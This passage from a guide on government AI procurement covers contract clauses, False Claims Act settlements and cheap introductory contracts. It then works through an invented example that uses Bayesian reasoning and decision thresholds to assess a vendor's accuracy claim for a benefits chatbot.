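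Stricter terms might have driven some vendors away. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that even after the changes, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. If nobody has defined the test, a vendor can't sensibly promise to pass it, and an official can't easily prove that the vendor failed.

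The European Union's model contract clauses for AI leave more for the buyer to fill in. A group of public buyers and specialists supported by the European Commission publishes the clauses and updated them in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Unlike GSA's clause, they aren't limited to language models, and the high-risk version has an annex where the parties write down the required accuracy and how they will measure it. But the clauses are voluntary and leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a city that copied only the clauses would have no agreed refund if the system missed the required accuracy.

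### What happens to vendors that make false statements

Under the False Claims Act, the law at issue in the MORSE Corp case, the federal government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, rather than just a refund. The Act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, so a vendor can be liable even if it never checked its claim. Whistleblowers who bring successful cases usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

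Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud* notes that the Justice Department reached several such settlements over cybersecurity in 2025. Besides MORSE Corp's $4.6 million settlement, they included the following:

| Company | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services and its parent, Centene | $11.25 million | It certified that it met security rules while failing to scan for and fix known weaknesses on time |
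| Illumina | $9.8 million | It sold gene-sequencing systems to agencies without an adequate security programme |
| Raytheon, its parent RTX, and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Raytheon did defence work on an internal system that lacked required safeguards |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | It reported a security score of 98 for an environment that didn't really exist |

These cases also ended in settlements, not court findings. Whistleblowers brought the Illumina, Raytheon and Georgia Tech cases, so the government learned of the problems from insiders, not from checking the paperwork. That should worry buyers who rely on documents, as well as dishonest vendors, whose employees can earn large rewards for reporting them.

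The payments are small for the largest companies. RTX had revenue of about $80 billion in 2024, so $8.4 million is roughly one hour of revenue. The legal costs and bad publicity may hurt more than the payment.

All these cases are about security, where written requirements made it possible to check the statements. An accuracy claim with no stated measure would be much harder to prove false, which is another reason to restate it with a measure before signing. McCarter & English warns that vendors may also face False Claims Act cases if they break the new rules on unbiased AI. Many states have similar false claims laws, and a city's lawyer can say whether they cover the city's purchases.

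Prosecutors have also charged an individual, Danielle Hillmer, with wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing federal audits, according to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies her as a former product manager at Accenture Federal Services. Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 she falsely told government customers that a cloud platform had the required security controls. The platform's users included the US Army. Prosecutors also allege that she obstructed audits of the product by concealing security issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Accenture Employee Charged Over Cybersecurity Fraud*. An indictment is not a finding of guilt.

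If the allegations are true, agencies received assurances based on assessments in which someone inside the company had tried to mislead the assessors. The threat of prosecution may make other managers more careful about what they sign, but prosecution is far from certain. Hogan Lovells points out that charges against the security chief of SolarWinds, a software company, were dismissed only weeks before the Hillmer indictment. An official can still ask a named executive to sign the restated claim, since people tend to check a statement more carefully when they have to sign it.

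### The risk in a one-dollar contract

In 2025 federal agencies could get OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Hickok reports that OpenAI's contract ran until August 2026 and that xAI's lasts for 18 months from September 2025. GSA has continued to arrange discounts with end dates. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes one that lasts until 30 September 2028.

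A very low price undermines a contract's other protections. Under a $1 contract, a full refund is worth $1, and a cap of 25% of the order would limit the vendor's liability to 25 cents.

The larger cost comes at renewal. Suppose that after a free year a vendor charges $100,000 a year, while an equally good rival charges $60,000. Moving to the rival would cost $90,000 in retraining and transferring documents. Over the next year, staying costs $100,000 and leaving costs $150,000, so an official with a one-year budget will stay. Over three years, leaving is cheaper, at $270,000 against $300,000. The $90,000 cost of switching also gives the office a reason to excuse a poor result in a repeat test.

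Microsoft's free security upgrades show how well this can work for a vendor. Its chief executive had pledged the government $150 million in technical services alongside the upgrades. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan "was successful beyond what any of us could have imagined", though the company says it only meant to help the government.

Low prices also let an office try a system without committing much money. At the 2025 prices, an agency could have bought both ChatGPT and Gemini for $1.47 and tested them on the same cases before depending on either. To keep that advantage, the official should get the renewal price in writing before anyone starts using the system, and set a date for deciding whether to leave. GSA warns that usage costs can also grow quickly and advises agencies to set usage limits.

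## Working through one purchase from claim to decision

In this invented example, a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about food aid, housing help and other benefits when the benefits office is closed. The vendor claims the chatbot is 95% accurate and supplies a completed fact sheet, a clean SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an "in process" government listing. All numbers about the city, vendor and chatbot are illustrative.

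The official restates the claim: the version on offer correctly and completely answers at least 95% of the questions residents send the office. To keep the arithmetic short, the official considers only two possibilities, that the chatbot is right 95% of the time or 85%. The lower figure is realistic. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles on difficult questions about SNAP, the federal food aid programme, and it answered 85% correctly.

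### A starting estimate

Before looking at the vendor's material, the official needs to estimate the probability that the claim is true. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026), a paper about evidence in criminal trials, suggests comparing a belief with drawing a ball from an urn. The official imagines drawing one ball at random from an urn of 100. They think the claim is less likely to be true than the ball is to be red if 50 of the balls are red, but more likely than if only 10 are. They settle on 20 red balls, which is a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25.

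Next, the official estimates what share of vendors with true claims would have each item, and what share of vendors with false claims would. Dividing the first share by the second gives the item's likelihood ratio.

| Item | True claim | False claim | Ratio | Reason | Confidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95% accurate" | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | Some vendors of weaker chatbots would advertise less | 27% |
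| Fact sheet | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | Anyone can fill it in, but careless vendors leave more blanks | 33% |
| SOC 2 report | 78% | 60% | 1.3 | It covers security, and careful companies may build better products | 39% |
| ISO certificate | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | The company has to keep records of how its AI performs | 49% |
| "In process" listing | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | It concerns an unfinished security review | 49% |

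The official multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn and ends with odds of 0.95, a probability of 49%. Together, the five items seem to have more than doubled the official's confidence, though none is impressive on its own.

### When several documents share one source

The official then asks where the 95% came from. The vendor sends a spreadsheet of 200 questions and answers. Its own staff wrote the questions and marked 190 of the answers correct. The fact sheet quotes this result. The SOC 2 accountant looked at the spreadsheet to confirm that the vendor tests each release. The ISO certifier accepted it as a record of performance, but nobody outside the company re-marked the answers.

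If the vendor's staff chose easy questions, all four items would look the same as they do now, so the official can't use the ratios in the table as if each item were new evidence. The ratio for the ISO certificate should compare only vendors that already have such a spreadsheet. Among those, a vendor with a false claim can get the certificate about as easily as one with a true claim, so the ratio is close to 1.

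Food chemists have the same problem with laboratory certificates that list dozens of test results for one jar of honey. Walker, Cowen and colleagues (2022), in *Honey authenticity*, explain that three unrelated findings with a ratio of 5 each can be multiplied to give 125. They recommend keeping only the larger ratio when two findings are strongly correlated. Under that rule, the official keeps only one ratio of 1.5, and confidence falls from 49% to 27%.

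An official who can't find out how much the documents overlap can calculate the lowest and highest confidence they could justify together. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends such "what if" exercises to engineers. In its example, two pieces of evidence each justify 49% confidence in a claim. Together they justify 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

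Specialists make this mistake too. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* reviewed 22 British health technology assessments, of which 16 considered combinations of medical tests. Most of those 16 either assumed the tests were unrelated or didn't discuss the question. A nonexpert can catch the problem by asking, "If this spreadsheet were wrong, which of the other documents would still be useful evidence?"

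### What 100 questions add

The city now runs its own trial on 100 questions from last year's emails, all in English, and the chatbot gets 92 right. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would score exactly 92 about 6.5% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time would do so about 1.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4.2, which raises confidence from 27% to 61%.

That is more than the five items would have contributed even with the double counting (1.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.8). The trial is good evidence partly because it could have gone badly for the vendor.

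| Right out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 160 | 98% |
| 92 | 4.2 | 61% |
| 90 | 0.38 | 12% |
| 88 | 0.03 | 1% |

These figures are less decisive than they look, because the official has left out the possibility that the true accuracy could be 91%. The ordinary margin of error puts it between 85% and 96%.

### How confident the city needs to be

Whether 61% is enough depends on what the city gains if the claim is true and what people lose if it is false. Suppose residents would ask the chatbot 20,000 questions a year and the vendor charges $40,000. Each right answer saves the city $10 in calls to staff. A benefits officer estimates the cost of a wrong answer by reading the eight mistakes from the trial. Six would have done no harm, one would have cost a claimant $220 in food aid, and one would have made a family miss a $500 payment, for an average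 loss of $90 per mistake.

| | Right 95% of the time | Right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from right answers | $190,000 | $170,000 |
| Claimants' losses from wrong answers | $90,000 | $270,000 |
| Price | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Result | $60,000 gain | $140,000 loss |

The city should open the service if the chance of the gain, multiplied by its size, is larger than the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. That gives a decision threshold:

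required confidence = loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 140,000 ÷ 200,000 = 70%

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm. That treatment is worth giving if the probability of disease is above 10%. The city's threshold is much higher because its possible loss is more than twice its possible gain.

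At 61%, the city shouldn't open the chatbot to the public yet. An official who multiplied all the document ratios would have reached 80% after the trial and bought the chatbot, so the double counting would have changed the decision.

Leaving out the claimants' losses would change it too. Those losses don't come out of the city's budget, and if they aren't counted, even the weaker chatbot appears to save the city $130,000 a year.

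### Buying, limiting, testing or refusing

The city could let only its own staff use the chatbot, but the Los Angeles study gives little support for relying on staff to catch its mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 questions each. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied. A wrong suggestion lowered the caseworkers' accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

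The chatbot still helped overall, because the questions were hard. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, and those with an 80–93% accurate chatbot got 73%. They took about as long either way, so a city should not expect to save time.

The benefit depended heavily on how hard the question was. By the study's figures, a chatbot has to be right a little over 80% of the time on easy questions before it helps caseworkers at all, but on the hardest ones, accuracy below 20% is enough. The 80% figure rests on only four questions. Even so, the results suggest that staff should use the chatbot when they are stuck and not for questions they can already answer.

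The caseworkers weren't supposed to consult Google or other tools during the test, so the city assumes that its staff would gain only a quarter as much on hard questions. With 1,000 such questions a year, that means roughly 90 to 110 more correct answers. Each is worth about $100 because it replaces a $90 loss with a $10 saving. If staff licences cost $6,000, the city would net $3,000 to $5,000 whether the chatbot is right 85% or 95% of the time, so it can choose this option without settling the vendor's claim.

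The estimate of 1,000 questions a year may be optimistic. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report on a 14-week pilot of the Los Angeles chatbot, which answered only from sources its makers had checked. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, asking an average of 14 questions each. At that rate, about one question a week, the city would need about 20 regular users to reach 1,000 a year, and use declined during the pilot.

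The official also considers more testing. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the rule that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens next. The official doesn't ask for another certificate based on the same spreadsheet, because it wouldn't change the decision. Another 100 test questions could change it, and would take staff about 12 hours.

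At these prices the chatbot breaks even at 92% accuracy, which is exactly what it scored on the first batch. The city therefore sets the pass mark for the second batch at 94%, so that a chatbot that passes would average at least 93% across the two. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 95% would have about a 77% chance of passing the second batch.

The second batch should come from somewhere other than the email folder, such as notes of phone calls, because people who write emails may ask simpler questions than people who phone, and 1,000 more emails wouldn't reveal that. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a similar problem with a safety system that gets through 4,603 test cases without failing. This result gives engineers 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If they are only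 99% sure that the cases resemble real use, their doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, and more cases of the same kind can't remove the extra doubt.

| Option | Decision |
|---|---|
| Open it to the public | Not yet, because the city needs 70% confidence and has 61% |
| Limit it to staff with hard questions | Yes, because it pays in both cases |
| Test further | Yes, with 100 questions from phone calls |
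| Refuse | Only if the vendor won't allow the second test or sell staff licences |

### A worse start and a higher-stakes use

Suppose the official had started at 10%, perhaps because two other vendors' claims had recently turned out to be false. The same evidence would then raise the estimate to 41%, and the decision would be the same. With strong enough evidence, the starting guess hardly matters. A second score of 94 would raise this more sceptical official's estimate to 97% and the original official's to 99%.

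The vendor suggests that the chatbot could also take on a higher-stakes task, deciding who is eligible for benefits. The city handles 5,000 applications a year, and its officers decide 97% of them correctly. A wrong decision costs a claimant $2,000 on average, and the chatbot would save $30 of staff time on each application.

If the vendor's claim is true, the chatbot would make 250 wrong decisions a year and the officers would make 150. The 100 extra mistakes would cost claimants $200,000, while the city would save $150,000. The city should refuse, since claimants would lose more than the city would save even if the claim were certain to be true.

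The result depends on how accurate the officers are. If they were right only 94% of the time, a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would make fewer mistakes, and the same method would give a threshold of 75%. The city would still fall well short, because its confidence would go back to about 27%. Its trial tested whether the chatbot could answer questions, which is a different task from applying the rules to a household's documents. Having an officer approve each decision wouldn't solve the problem either, given how often caseworkers followed wrong suggestions.

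### Recording "unknown"

Some of the official's questions still have no answer. In the report to the council, the official should list each of these as a finding, with what would settle it and what the city will do in the meantime. The official should not leave them out or write "no concerns identified", which a council member could easily read as good news.

| Question | Finding | What would settle it | Until then |
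|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is it in Spanish? | Unknown. The trial had no Spanish questions | 100 questions in Spanish | Staff answer Spanish speakers themselves |
| Does the company that runs the model keep residents' questions? | Unknown. The SOC 2 report leaves that company out, and the vendor hasn't answered two requests | That company's own report or contract | Staff don't enter names or case numbers |
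| When will the government review end? | Unknown. The vendor gave no date | A dated reply from the reviewing agency | The city gives the listing no weight |

When an answer is missing, the findings should show whether nobody asked the question or the vendor didn't answer it, because only the vendor's failure to answer is evidence about the vendor. TAIRC advises agencies to treat the record as incomplete if the vendor gave an answer only in a meeting or demonstration.

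Several unknowns don't add up to a modest pass. Walker and colleagues point out that inconclusive laboratory results stay inconclusive however many there are. They also want any report that omits the strength of its findings to be clearly labelled as unable to support a definite judgement. A city could put the same label on a vendor's summary.

### Handing the judgement to someone else

In medicine, referral is a proper decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* defines the decision threshold broadly enough to include sending a patient to a higher level of care. An official should likewise refer the purchase to a higher level when the choice depends on something they can't estimate, or when they have no authority to accept the loss on other people's behalf.

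Different people in this purchase are best placed to supply different numbers. A security specialist can judge the SOC 2 report, and a benefits officer can estimate the cost of a wrong answer. Bozza and colleagues recommend a similar division in court, where the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge supplies the starting odds. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* tells buyers, "You do not need to know it all or decide it all." It suggests that they ideally control matters such as the timeline and bid scoring, and can help bring in experts at the right moment.

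The official should ask the council a specific question, such as "Would you accept 1,000 wrong answers a year, or 3,000 if the vendor is mistaken, in exchange for answering residents at night?" Elected members can answer that, and they are the right people to do so. A general question like "Is this chatbot safe?" would probably get a vague reply. The official should also write down who accepted the risk. According to TAIRC, federal agencies already need a signed acceptance when AI is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people.

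If nobody suitable is available, the official should choose the option that does the least harm if the guesses are wrong, which here is staff use only.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Most of these numbers are guesses, and a critic could fairly say that "61%" makes a hunch look like a measurement. Lawyers have argued about this for decades. Hampson (2026), in *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, sums up their objection as "where do the numbers come from?" and offers judges a checklist that uses the same reasoning without numbers. It asks, for example, how likely the claim was at the outset and whether the pieces of evidence depend on one another. An official who dislikes arithmetic could answer the same questions in words, though nobody has yet tested whether the checklist improves decisions.

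Numbers and words have both misled people. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. They also recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently from one another.

The best argument for writing the guesses down is that people can then change them one at a time and see which ones matter.

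| Guess changed | Confidence | Threshold | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 70% | No |
| Start at 40% instead of 20% | 81% | 70% | Yes |
| Vendor's material is worth nothing | 51% | 70% | No |
| A false claim means 90% accuracy, not 85% | 17% | 40% | No |
| A wrong answer costs $45, not $90 | 61% | 5% | Yes |
| A wrong answer costs $180 | 61% | None is high enough | No |

The starting estimate matters, and someone who thinks 40% is more reasonable can now argue for it openly. But the cost of a wrong answer matters most. Halving it makes the public service worth opening almost regardless of whether the vendor's claim is true, and doubling it makes the service a bad idea even if the claim is certainly true.

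That $90 average came from eight mistakes, and more than half of the total came from one that would have cost a family $500. If that mistake had been harmless, the average would have been $27.50, and the public service would have paid for itself even at 85% accuracy. Before studying the vendor's certificates further, the official should ask benefits officers and a legal aid lawyer to estimate the cost of another 50 wrong answers, perhaps from the office's complaint files.
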